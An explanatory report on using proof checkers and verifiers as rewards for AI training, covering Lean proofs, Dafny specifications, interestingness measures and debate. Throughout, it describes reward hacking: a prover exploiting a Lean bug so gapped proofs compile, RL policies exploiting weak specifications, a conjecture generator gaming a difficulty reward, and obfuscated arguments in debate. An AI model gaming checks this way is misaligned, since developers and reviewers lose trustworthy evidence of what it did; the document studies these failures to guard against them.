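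A formal proof is a certificate, like the two prime factors of a large number, and checking it requires neither mathematical talent nor trust in whoever produced it. This makes it the strongest kind of verifiable reward. The refusals that cited an invented policy worked because they persuaded an AI judge, but a kernel, the small program that checks a proof, only tests whether each step follows the rules of the logic. As with any sound verifier, more optimisation pressure doesn't help a model get an invalid proof accepted. A kernel could still have bugs, but its small size makes it easier to inspect, and a second team can write another kernel to check the same proofs.

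### Proofs that nobody needs to read in full

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. The AI model Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, working largely on its own. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages and took months to verify. Lean checks the new proof, so nobody has to read it all, but a person still has to confirm that the last line states the right theorem. That is easy here because the theorem states only that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic compared its statement with the one in Lean's main mathematical library and checked the proof with a second, independent kernel.

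Unlike Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians already knew was true, the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture was an open problem until November 2026. It implies that a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question about a random string of bits with exponentially fewer looks at the string than an ordinary computer needs. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence found a complete proof on the third day of a run, using a non-public Anthropic model, and Lean accepted the proof.

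The conjecture itself is about polynomials. If a quantum computer looks at the string T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T. The *influence* of a bit is the change in the polynomial when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all strings. PSI's example is

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃.

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. The theorem guarantees that if a polynomial of this kind varies much, at least one bit has substantial influence, however many bits there are. An ordinary computer can therefore read one influential bit after another until the answer is nearly certain.

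Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, once blogged about an attempted solution that turned out to be wrong. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) believed the new proof before understanding it because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had gone through it. Aaronson also had to correct a claim on social media that the result had ended hopes of quantum supremacy. The result has no effect on Shor's algorithm for factoring numbers, for instance, because that algorithm relies on a repeating pattern that random strings lack. A kernel can certify a theorem, but people can still misunderstand what the theorem means, and certification doesn't show whether it was worth proving.

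#### Proving that programs don't crash

A theorem can also describe what a program does. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes with *fuzz tests*, which run code on many automatically generated inputs.

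The researchers turned existing fuzz tests into theorems. Each theorem states that a compiled test program will exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). Testing could never cover all of these inputs, because their number has more than 150 million digits. The kernel of Rocq, another proof assistant, checked the proofs. They came to about 180 million lines (OpenNET, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

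A library can satisfy its theorem and still do its job badly. An image decoder that turned every photograph into a blank square would pass unless the fuzz test included an assertion about the picture. The theorems also describe a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor, running one thread with a fixed amount of memory, so they apply to a real machine only as far as the model matches it. OpenNET reports that in one case Claude went beyond the absence of crashes and proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. This was possible because the standard already specified what zlib should do.

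### Incomplete proofs that passed the check

A training program has to run a proof assistant, read its output and turn the result into a reward. A policy can exploit mistakes in this surrounding software even if the proof assistant's kernel is sound.

Lean lets authors leave gaps in a proof by writing `sorry` in place of the missing steps. Lean fills each gap with a special axiom, `sorryAx`, from which any statement follows. The kernel then correctly confirms that the theorem follows from its axioms, but one of those axioms implies whatever the author left unproved. Training software therefore has to reject proofs with gaps, commonly by compiling the file and scanning for `sorry`.

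Lean 4.9.0 had a bug that defeated this method. A tactic called `apply?`, which looks for a known theorem that could finish a proof, sometimes left a gap in the proof without the usual `sorry` declaration. In 2025, the developers of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model that writes Lean proofs, reported that it had exploited the bug to get invalid proofs to compile.

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how often this model's proofs depended on `sorryAx`. They gave it 659 university-level competition math problems from PutnamBench and listed the axioms behind every proof that compiled. With 32 attempts per problem, 4 proofs compiled and passed the standard scan but relied on `sorryAx`. With 128 attempts, 8 did. When a search procedure broke the problems into smaller goals and focused on the promising ones, the counts were 11 and 19.

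Vamshi and Yang don't claim that the search procedure caused the higher counts. But the counts are large enough to distort a comparison between models. Another model, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, solved only 36 of the same problems with 128 attempts and the search procedure. The researchers conclude that anyone who evaluates proofs by compiling them should also audit them at the kernel level. This takes little work, because Lean can list the axioms that a finished theorem depends on, whichever tactic introduced them.

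An axiom check can't detect a valid proof of the wrong theorem. If a policy can edit the whole file, it might redefine "prime" to mean "greater than 1" and then prove an easy statement about "primes". gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, warns that many newcomers to Lean may not know the risks of trusting an AI-written proof just because it compiled. *Updates* proposes keeping the theorem statements in a separate directory and using two tools, SafeVerify and Comparator, to check finished proofs against them. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) applies the same principle to training by computing the reward only from information the policy can't fabricate.

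People can also skip the check themselves. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), part of a public dispute with the cryptography company Cryspen, accuses it of doing this with code for an encryption standard called ML-KEM. Symbolic Software reports that the build settings made the proof system accept one module's proofs without checking them, while a status page listed the module as verified. It also reports that the formal specification computed a different function from the standard. If so, even a complete, checked proof would only have shown that the code matched the wrong function.

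### Specifications that allow the wrong program

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. A programmer writes a *precondition*, which limits the inputs the program has to handle, and a *postcondition*, which states what must be true of the output. Dafny then tries to prove automatically that the code always satisfies the postcondition. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts a list of whole numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in order:

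```
method Sort(input: seq<int>) returns (output: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |output| ==> output[i] <= output[j]
{
  output := [];
}
```

The line that begins with `ensures` requires that no item be larger than a later one. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no items in the wrong order, so Dafny correctly accepts the program. Some obvious repairs leave other loopholes:

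| Postcondition | Wrong output that satisfies it for the input [3, 1, 3, 2] |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | [ ] |
| It also has the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0, 0] |
| Every item in it also occurs in the input | [1, 1, 1, 1] |
| Every item in the input also occurs in it | [1, 1, 2, 3] |
| The output is in order and contains exactly the input's items, each the same number of times | None |

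Each of the middle rows adds a condition to the ones above it. The last postcondition allows only one output for each input. It still doesn't limit running time, so a program that tried every possible ordering would pass, even though it might not finish sorting 30 items within a human lifetime.

*DafnyCert* (2026) calls a specification weak if two programs can both satisfy it but return different outputs for the same valid input. Running both programs on that input shows the weakness. This test works well for sorting, but it would also flag a specification that correctly allows several answers, such as any route between two towns. A specification can also be strong but wrong, for example if it requires descending order when the user wanted ascending. Weak specifications occur in verified software too. IronSpec, an earlier tool that *DafnyCert* cites, found ten specification bugs in six verified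 Dafny systems, and each bug allowed an incorrect program to pass.

#### High acceptance rates with little to prove

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced a published method in which a language model solves Python problems by first writing the program in Dafny. They had Claude Opus 4.7 generate ten programs for each of 164 short problems. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs, but only 5.3 percent of those accepted had any postcondition, and only 1.9 percent had one that referred to a definition in the accompanying specification.

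For the other programs, Dafny proved basic properties, such as that they eventually stop, but it had no statement of the correct output to check them against. The method's own example prompt had no postcondition, so the model wasn't cheating by leaving them out. The 1.9 percent figure understates the number of useful specifications, because the researchers' check rejects a good postcondition that is written out in full without referring to a named definition. The 5.3 percent figure is therefore safer evidence that Dafny verified most of these programs without checking that their output was correct.

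The researchers' own system requires at least one postcondition that uses a definition from the specification. In their tests on two sets of Rust programming problems, 11.5 and 14.8 percent of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. They give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the definition of a correct maximum requires only that the answer isn't negative, the program can return 0 for [5, 3, 7] and pass verification.

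#### Training against weak specifications

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained open-source models on programming tasks with Dafny specifications already written, rewarding programs that the verifier accepted. The average reward rose from 2.2 to 58.1 percent. Tan then found that the models were exploiting gaps in the specifications instead of writing the intended programs.

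To fix this, Tan removed tasks with weak or exploitable specifications. On the remaining tasks, Tan let the model read the verifier's error messages and revise its program over several turns, and the pass rate rose from 9.7 to 31.1 percent. This gain is smaller than the first but more believable. It doesn't measure how much of the 58.1 percent was reward hacking, because the tasks and the training method both changed.

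### Rewarding strong specifications

Good specifications are scarce because they are slow to write. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that two computer scientists needed about 220 hours to write specifications for 50 beginner-level programs, or more than four hours per program. Yan, Che and colleagues therefore trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to write specifications for existing Dafny code.

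A verifier can confirm that a specification is true of the code, but a model rewarded for passing this check can earn the reward by writing weak specifications. *SpecRL* (2026) gives the extreme case of `ensures true`, a postcondition that every program satisfies. The verifier can't distinguish it from an accurate specification, because both are true.

Re:Form's remedy is to compare each specification with a reference, and to reward it for being at least as strong. Let P and Q be the precondition and postcondition that the model wrote, and P* and Q* those of the reference. The model's specification is at least as strong if

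- P* implies P, so it covers every input that the reference covers, and
- P* and Q together imply Q*, so it promises at least as much about the output.

These are logical statements, so the verifier can try to prove them, and the wording of the specification doesn't matter. Suppose the code sorts correctly, and the reference accepts any list and requires the output to be in order with exactly the input's items. Here is how four possible specifications would do:

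| Model's specification | True of the code? | Covers every input? | Implies the reference's postcondition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | Yes | Yes | No |
| If the input is empty, the output is in order with exactly the input's items | Yes | No | Yes |
| The output has length 0 and also has length 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| The output is in order with exactly the input's items | Yes | Yes | Yes |

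The impossible postcondition in the third row passes the implication test because a contradiction implies everything, but it earns no reward because no code can satisfy it. The precondition in the second row leaves little to prove because it excludes almost every input. Models make milder versions of this mistake even when they aren't rewarded for it. In *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for verified programming, a model wrote a precondition that required a number k to be smaller than the count of distinct items in a list, although the task also allowed the two to be equal.

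Yan and colleagues first trained their models on example specifications, after which even the smallest was better than leading commercial models at writing Dafny that passed the verifier. Reinforcement learning improved the results further, including on DafnyComp, a test whose programs combine several functions and are harder than those in training. The trained models beat all the strong baselines on that test. The share of specifications stronger than the reference also grew, which a reward for copying the reference would have discouraged.

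The remedy needs a trusted reference specification. If the reference requires only that a list be in order, a model that writes the same incomplete specification earns full reward. To avoid the cost of human-written specifications, Yan and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the references for about 20,000 functions, and Dafny checked that each was true of its code. This check doesn't establish that a reference is complete. It also doesn't establish that the code does what its author intended, because a reference that accurately describes a program's faults passes too.

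*SpecRL* replaces the reference with examples of wrong outputs. Once a specification passes the verifier, its reward depends on the share of these outputs it rejects. For a sorting program given [3, 1, 3, 2], a developer might list [3, 1, 3, 2], [ ], [0, 0, 0, 0] and [1, 1, 2, 3] as wrong. A specification that only requires the output to be in order rejects the first of these, or 25 percent, while the full sorting specification rejects all four. Partial scores let a policy improve gradually. But the examples work like a test suite, so a specification can still allow any error they don't include.

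### Checking a specification against other descriptions

Developers can also test a specification by having an adversary look for incorrect programs that satisfy it. *SWE-Proof* (2026) does this for changes to real software. An AI agent reads the specification and the surrounding code, then tries to write programs that satisfy the specification but do something the request forbids. Two incorrect programs passed an early version of one specification for Django, a tool for building websites, so the researchers strengthened it. The agent then submitted 20 programs against the new version. One couldn't be translated for the verifier, and none of the other 19 was an incorrect program that satisfied the specification. This is good evidence that the specification is hard to exploit, but a policy in training may make many thousands of attempts.

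An adversary has to know what the request forbids. Clover, a method Sun and colleagues published in 2024, instead checks whether a program's code, ordinary-language description and formal specification agree. Dafny checks the code against the specification. For the other comparisons, a language model reconstructs one of the three from another, for example by writing new code from the description alone, and the system checks whether the reconstruction matches the original.

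Yan and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which one specification would come from the user's request and another from the code, and the verifier would test whether they are equivalent. Suppose the request is to sort a list, but the code also removes duplicates. The specification from the request would require every copy of an item, while the one from the code would require only one. The verifier would detect the difference but couldn't determine which specification the user wanted.

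The comparison is informative only if the two specifications come from separate readings. A model that sees the code while it interprets the request may adjust its interpretation to fit the code, just as AI judges were influenced by the answers they were supposed to recompute. Even with separate readings, the same model may misread an ambiguous word the same way twice. Part of Clover's check is also still an AI judgment, because a language model decides whether two ordinary-language descriptions mean the same thing.

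### Translating informal claims

*Beyond Type-checking* (2026) observes that a computer can evaluate code and proofs reliably only once the specification captures what the user wants. Writing such a specification is much harder for some problems than others. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line and uses only whole numbers. But in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project Tan mentions to formalise a result in advanced mathematics, a team of experts spent a month translating just the statement of the key intermediate theorem, because they first had to define the objects in it.

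Those mathematicians had an exact meaning to translate, but a request for a program often leaves cases open. For example, somebody has to decide what the program should return when asked for the largest number in an empty list. Other claims have no agreed formal meaning. In the example of the feverish baby, a developer could define the advice as correct if it tells the parent to seek urgent care whenever a baby under three months has a temperature of at least 38°C. A proof could then show that a program always gives this advice when the age and temperature it receives meet the rule. It couldn't show that the rule is good medicine, that the parent measured the temperature properly, or that the wording would lead a worried parent to act in time.

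## Measures of which theorems are interesting

A proof checker can settle whether a theorem is true, but not whether it was worth proving. Lean will accept 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on without end. An early program for automated reasoning listed every consequence of its axioms. Gangloff (2026) notes in *What makes a theorem interesting?* that this produces almost nothing people would recognise as mathematics.

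The problem arises when a system explores mathematics without a set goal. When a person supplies the theorem, that person has already decided it is worth proving. *Learning Formal Mathematics* (2024) compares mathematics with chess and Go. The rules of a game determine who has won, and the rules of logic determine whether a proof is correct, but no rule determines which statement to work on. If a policy earned reward for every accepted proof, it could keep proving sums of small numbers. It also needs a reward for proving valuable theorems, but no program can check a theorem's value the way Lean checks its proof.

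### Five proposed measures

Each of these measures has a sensible rationale, but each would give a high score to some true but worthless theorem. The examples of such theorems below are invented.

#### Long proofs of short statements

One measure divides the length of a theorem's proof by the length of its statement. A high ratio means a few words sum up a lot of reasoning. Gangloff credits this measure to Patel and colleagues, who checked it against how much a theorem helps compress the rest of its library.

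"The digits of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ add up to 1,366" would score well. The statement is short, but a proof with every step written out has to include the calculation of a 302-digit number and the sum of its digits. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes only a few lines, as Gangloff points out, so that theorem gets a low ratio even though it is one of the best known in mathematics.

The ratio also depends on who wrote the proof. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2026) trained a model to simplify AI-written Lean proofs, and it shortened them by 87 percent on one benchmark. Shortening a proof that much lowers the theorem's ratio by 87 percent, although the theorem is the same. A policy that writes its own proofs could raise the ratio by padding them.

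#### Barely provable statements

A problem that is just within a model's reach can teach it more than one that is easy or impossible. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, had one model, the Conjecturer, write Lean problems and another, the Solver, attempt each problem eight times. If the Solver succeeds in a share s of its attempts, the Conjecturer's reward for difficulty is

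1 − s,

or zero if the Solver never succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30 percent. One success in eight therefore earns 0.875, and four earn 0.5.

Here is a worthless theorem that might score well: "For every whole number n, n is prime, or n + 1 is a square, or n² + n is even, or n³ ends in 4." Only the third claim is always true. The proof is easy for a Solver that notices this, but one that keeps trying to prove the other claims will usually fail.

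The Conjecturer exploited its reward in a similar way. When it earned reward for difficulty alone, more than 80 percent of its problems eventually had conclusions that joined several claims with "or", compared with fewer than 10 percent of the problems the researchers wanted to solve. Its conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the normal length. It gave the Solver more usable practice problems than before, but they were less helpful.

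Bailey and colleagues then added an AI critic that marked down messy or irrelevant problems, and the problems' conclusions stayed close to normal. The projected share of target problems that the Solver would eventually solve rose from 65.5 to 67.1 percent. This 1.6-point gain is small, given that the researchers advise caution about differences below 1.1 points.

#### Compression

*Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (Bengio and Malkin, 2024) suggests that a good body of theorems is like a good scientific theory, which is short but explains a lot. A new theorem is valuable if adding it to the collection makes many more statements provable within a fixed number of steps, without making the collection much longer. This rules out some tricks. Joining a hundred theorems with "and" gains nothing, because the result is about as long as the hundred separate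 theorems. An ugly variant of a known theorem also gains nothing if it doesn't help prove anything new.

Nobody can calculate this for all provable statements, so Gangloff calculates what a theorem saves within one library. If u later proofs use the theorem, stating it once instead of repeating its proof each time saves

(u − 1) × length of proof − length of statement.

If the statement of a + b + c + d = d + c + b + a has length 15, its proof has length 30, and 1,000 later proofs use it, then it saves 999 × 30 − 15 = 29,955. The identity is useful, but nobody would call it a discovery. By the same measure, a celebrated theorem that only one later proof uses would score below zero.

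*Compression is all you need* (2026) proposes a variant that also credits results that other high-scoring results depend on. It leaves a systematic comparison with human judgments of interestingness to future work.

#### Use in later proofs

A simpler measure counts the later proofs that use a theorem. Some versions give more weight to uses by important results, as search engines do with links between web pages. Bengio and Whitammer suggest such counts as an easily computed substitute for compression. The rationale is that people return to a theorem because it helps them.

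An agent that also writes the later proofs can inflate the number of times a theorem is used. It could prove that every multiple of 84 is even, then use this to prove that 84 is even, that 168 is even, and so on. Each new proof adds one use of the first theorem, so the agent can raise the count to a thousand by writing a thousand of them.

#### The verdict of an AI critic

An AI critic can weigh considerations that no formula includes. In *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures by Encoding How Theorems Build on One Another* (2026), such a critic scores conjectures from 1 to 3 for interest, ambition and the need for new ideas. An interest score of 1 means few people would care about the result, and 3 means it would significantly advance its area. The critic can search the literature and run calculations, and it can stop work on a conjecture by raising a serious enough objection.

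Suppose an agent defines the "resonance" of a knot and a prime as the number of crossings times the prime, minus the prime times the number of crossings, then proves that the resonance is always zero. Lean would accept the proof. The agent might summarize the result as a universal law connecting knots and primes, and a critic that relied on the summary could give it top marks. Careful critics would catch this example, but AI judges have accepted equally empty answers from policies trained to score well with them.

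Even without such pressure, AI critics are an imperfect guide to what people find interesting. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) found that language models broadly agreed with people about which mathematics problems were interesting, but didn't reproduce the variation in people's judgments or the reasons people gave for them.

### Searching for a measure automatically

In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025), Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues had a language model look for a better measure. Their agent starts with a few concepts and builds new ones using fixed rules. For example, one rule can add "for some z" to "x times z equals y", which gives the definition of "x divides y". Other rules produce conjectures, which an automatic prover tries to settle.

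Each measure is a Python program that reads a concept and the theory so far and returns a score. It can use information such as how many examples the concept has, how many steps it took to build, and which other concepts depend on it. The agent uses the scores to decide what to develop next.

To test a program, the researchers let the agent explore for 60 seconds at a time and counted how many items it rediscovered from a fixed list. For number theory, the list had 180 definitions, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook. For a 27-element number system called a finite field, it had 67. A concept therefore deserves a high score if developing it later leads to items on the list. Over 64 rounds, GPT-4o-mini read the best programs so far and wrote new ones. In a version of the search called EvoAbstract, the model also periodically extracted useful parts of good programs for later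 programs to reuse.

| How the agent chose what to develop | Items found, starting from zero, "add one" and equality | Items found, starting from basic arithmetic | Items found, finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Fewest construction steps (best hand-written measure) | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Programs GPT-4o wrote without a search, average | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Best program from the search | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
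| Best program from the search with reusable parts | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

The search clearly beat the hand-written measures, though reusable parts made little consistent difference. Starting from zero, "add one" and equality, the agent developed addition, multiplication, divisibility and a function that counts a number's divisors. It also reached prime numbers when it started from basic arithmetic. It rarely found the conjectures on the lists, and its best averages were about 13 percent of the number theory items and 17 percent of the finite field items.

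The best programs gave too high a score to equality, which is useful early in exploration, and the agent went on to produce many redundant or vacuous statements about it. The test penalised these statements only through the time they wasted. It also gave zero to both vacuous concepts and original, important ones, because neither were on the list. Tsoukalas and colleagues have shown that a program can learn to rediscover some of the concepts in a textbook, but a measure for open-ended exploration also has to give high scores to good ideas that aren't in a textbook.

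### Learning from what mathematicians select

Gangloff instead uses mathematicians' choices as data. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, contains 237,115 suitable hand-written theorems. Gangloff recorded which ones contributors had marked as a file's main results, which appeared on four curated lists, and which had names, such as Fermat's little theorem.

A statistical model then learned to predict these choices from features that are available as soon as a theorem is proved. These include the length of the statement, the ratio of proof length to statement length, the longest chain of earlier results beneath the theorem, and the number of areas of mathematics its proof draws on. The model's prediction is a weighted sum of the features. The table shows how often each measure ranked a selected theorem above an unselected one from the same area. Guessing would score 50 percent.

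| Measure | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in later proofs | 58.1% | 63.0% | 63.4% |
| Ratio of proof to statement | 68.5% | 66.6% | 69.3% |
| Longest chain of earlier results | 72.5% | 71.5% | 70.8% |
| AI judge that sees only the statement | 75.9% | 81.4% | 76.7% |
| All early features combined | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| Early features and AI judge | 81.3% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

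The combined features did better than any single feature. The AI judge, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, roughly matched the combined features when it was also given the proofs, and did better on the curated lists. Gangloff attributes this to the model having information about which results mathematicians teach and celebrate, which no feature of a theorem contains.

Mathematicians' tastes also had a lot in common. A single set of weights, used for all three kinds of selection, kept 91 to 99 percent of the model's advantage over guessing on each. Separate weights for algebra, probability and other areas didn't improve the predictions. In research papers, individual authors had small but stable preferences of their own. Gangloff doesn't call the shared taste objective, because all these people belong to a similar mathematical culture.

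The model could also predict some later choices. When trained on the curated lists as they stood at four past dates, it ranked theorems that curators added later above the others 80 to 85 percent of the time. It was less accurate at predicting which results later papers would cite. Even with the AI judge's help, it ranked a cited result above an uncited one from the same paper only 60 percent of the time.

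Selection is an imperfect proxy for interest because, as Gangloff notes, a theorem may become prominent because its author is famous, because it came first, or because it is easy to teach. For a training reward, the bigger problem is that Mathlib contains only theorems that somebody thought worth writing down. Nobody has trained a policy to maximize Gangloff's measure, so its accuracy on these theorems, like an AI judge's accuracy on a fixed test set, doesn't show whether it would stay accurate during training.

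One of Gangloff's experiments suggests how a policy might exploit the measure. A language model wrote dull variants of 1,467 selected theorems, such as special cases and weaker versions, and a prover confirmed which were true. Using features of the theorems but not the surrounding text, the measure ranked the original first in 33 percent of groups, compared with 21 percent for guessing. When it hadn't trained on special cases, it ranked the original above a special case in only 16 percent of pairs. An exploring agent can produce thousands of special cases, so it would easily find this weakness.

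### Whether later usefulness justifies a measure

A theorem can be useful for worthless purposes, as the lemma about multiples of 84 was, so showing that the theorems a measure favours are useful later isn't enough to defend the measure. A theorem that others depend on is valuable for that reason only if some of those others are valuable, and the chain has to end in results that people want for another reason.

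The researchers who measured usefulness chose these end points in advance. Bailey and colleagues wanted to solve a fixed set of problems, and Tsoukalas and colleagues wanted to recover a textbook. Practice problems are meant to help the Solver reach a target, so later usefulness justifies a measure once the goal is fixed, though it can't justify the choice of goal. For an agent with no set goal, usefulness is another proxy, and it takes longer to measure.

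Other mathematicians' use of a theorem may still be a better proxy, though a slower one, because it is hard for a policy to fake. Developers could use it to correct a faster measure, much as Reddy and Karmakar used real test results to refit a reward model. Unlike a program's test results, though, evidence of a theorem's use may take decades to arrive. Training requires immediate scores, so developers would probably train a model to predict later use and optimise the policy against those predictions, which are only a proxy for the use itself.

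Later use is also a weak predictor of which theorems mathematicians select. It was the least accurate measure for theorems in Gangloff's table, and adding it to the early features changed their accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. It did better for definitions, at 67.7 percent, compared with 60.9 percent for the early features and 54.9 percent for the AI judge. Gangloff concludes that people value theorems for their content and definitions for what they make possible.

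Counting how often proofs use a theorem misses some of its influence. Bengio and Whitammer mention that Fermat's Last Theorem led to modern algebraic number theory. This happened during centuries of attempts to prove it, before any proof could rely on it.

### How checking truth limits the damage

If a policy earns reward only when a proof checker accepts a complete proof of the exact statement, a bad measure of interest can lead it to fill a library with dull theorems but not false ones. In the medical experiments with rubrics, by contrast, policies could earn points with answers that contained more false claims.

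This makes mistakes about value easier to undo. If someone later finds a better measure, they can rank the same theorems again without rechecking any proofs. A pointless fact, such as the digit sum of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, is also safe to use in later proofs, whereas a false lemma could invalidate every proof that relies on it. An agent can therefore keep results whose value is uncertain. Gangloff suggests that an agent could do the same with new definitions, keeping them provisionally and judging them by what they help it prove.

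The protection doesn't limit waste, because there are infinitely many dull truths, and each takes computing time to prove and attention to read. Gangloff points out that agents already produce conjectures and lemmas faster than anyone can read them, so choosing among them has become the bottleneck.

A Lean check also covers only the formal statement. It would confirm that the resonance of every knot and prime is zero, but not that this reveals a connection between knots and primes. If an AI critic bases the reward for interest on the agent's own description, the agent can still earn it by making a false claim about a true theorem.

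## Training models to write arguments that others can check

Lean can check a claim only after someone has stated it formally, which nobody can do for most questions about research, medicine or everyday work. Some researchers have therefore tried to get similar protection from arguments in ordinary language. They propose to reward an answer only if it comes with a justification that a weaker checker, such as a person or a small model, can follow and use to verify the answer.

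An argument can convince a reader and still be wrong. Wen and colleagues' reading-comprehension model also argued for its answers, and training led reviewers to approve more of its wrong answers. Several methods below therefore add a second model that earns reward either for exposing mistakes or for hiding them.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two copies of a model by having them argue in front of a human judge. Each copy answers the same question, and then they take turns making short statements. The judge decides which copy gave the most true and useful information, and the winner gets the reward.

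For example, Alice and Bob might debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this one line of objections until one side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind, so the judge never sees a full comparison of the two places. If training works, the model learns to give answers that would survive a debate, and users can get those answers without holding a debate.

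The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A long calculation shows why that might be true. Suppose a bank account starts empty and has 1,024 transactions. Alice says the final balance is $5,310, Bob says it is $5,210, and the judge has time to check only one addition. The judge asks both for the balance after transaction 512. If they agree, the dispute must begin in the second half, and if they disagree, it must begin in the first. The judge then asks about the middle of that half, and so on. If Alice added $100 too much at transaction 700, the questions go like this:

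| Question | Balance after transaction | Do Alice and Bob agree? | Transactions still in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Yes | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | No | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | Yes | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | No | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | Yes | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | Yes | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | Yes | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | No | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | Yes | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | Yes | 700 |

Alice and Bob now agree on the balance before transaction 700 and disagree on the balance after it. The judge does that one addition and knows who is wrong. Alice can't avoid being caught by giving the true balance when asked about transaction 700, because her false total would then require a mistake in a later step, and the remaining questions would lead to it. Each question halves the number of steps in doubt, so n steps take about log₂ n questions, or about 20 for a million steps.

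Irving and colleagues prove a more general result using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Their judge is a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, it can answer the questions in the class P. If one model supplies an answer with supporting material, the judge can also check the answers to questions in NP, such as whether a number has a factor in a given range. With a debate between perfect players, it can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since real models won't play perfectly and people aren't algorithms.

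They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that could see only six pixels, and it identified 59.4 percent of the digits correctly without a debate. When two programs took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, the judge was right 88.9 percent of the time. The program arguing for the false digit had to name that digit in advance. It did much better when it could switch digits during the game.

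### What a debate needs

Debate spares the judge work that the debaters must still do. Bob can answer the question about transaction 512 only if he has done the additions. A weaker opponent who merely suspected the total was wrong could not answer it.

The claim also has to divide into steps that end in one the judge can settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One model submits a large change to a program, and another claims that a function in the change returns the wrong value. The models trace their disagreement to a library, then to its documentation, and finally to which version of the library the company has installed. A person can check the installed version without understanding the rest of the change.

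Many disagreements can't be settled by looking up a fact. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that people often have to weigh several pieces of evidence together, while a debate follows only one line of argument. They suggest that one debater could summarise all the evidence and let the other attack any part of it, but they don't know whether this works in general. Two debaters who disagree about whether a research idea is promising may simply end up with different estimates of its chances of success.

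Even when a debate reaches a simple question, the judge has to answer it correctly, and people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small number of judging errors can cause a large error in what a model learns. It also identifies cases in which an adversarial debate isn't the best way to learn from a judge.

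*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) lists what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to stop an AI research agent from sabotaging its company's work. The agent must have become good at debate, an agent that is good at debate must be mostly honest, it must stay that way while in use, and the company must be able to tolerate some errors. Debates between people have cast doubt on the link between winning and honesty.

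### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe people debating physics problems before human judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it has no prime factors at all. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. A debater who could reliably tell would be able to find a factor by repeated halving, just as the judge found transaction 700. Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool a judge,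 because it looks different from an honest one, but the physics arguments were harder to distinguish from honest ones.

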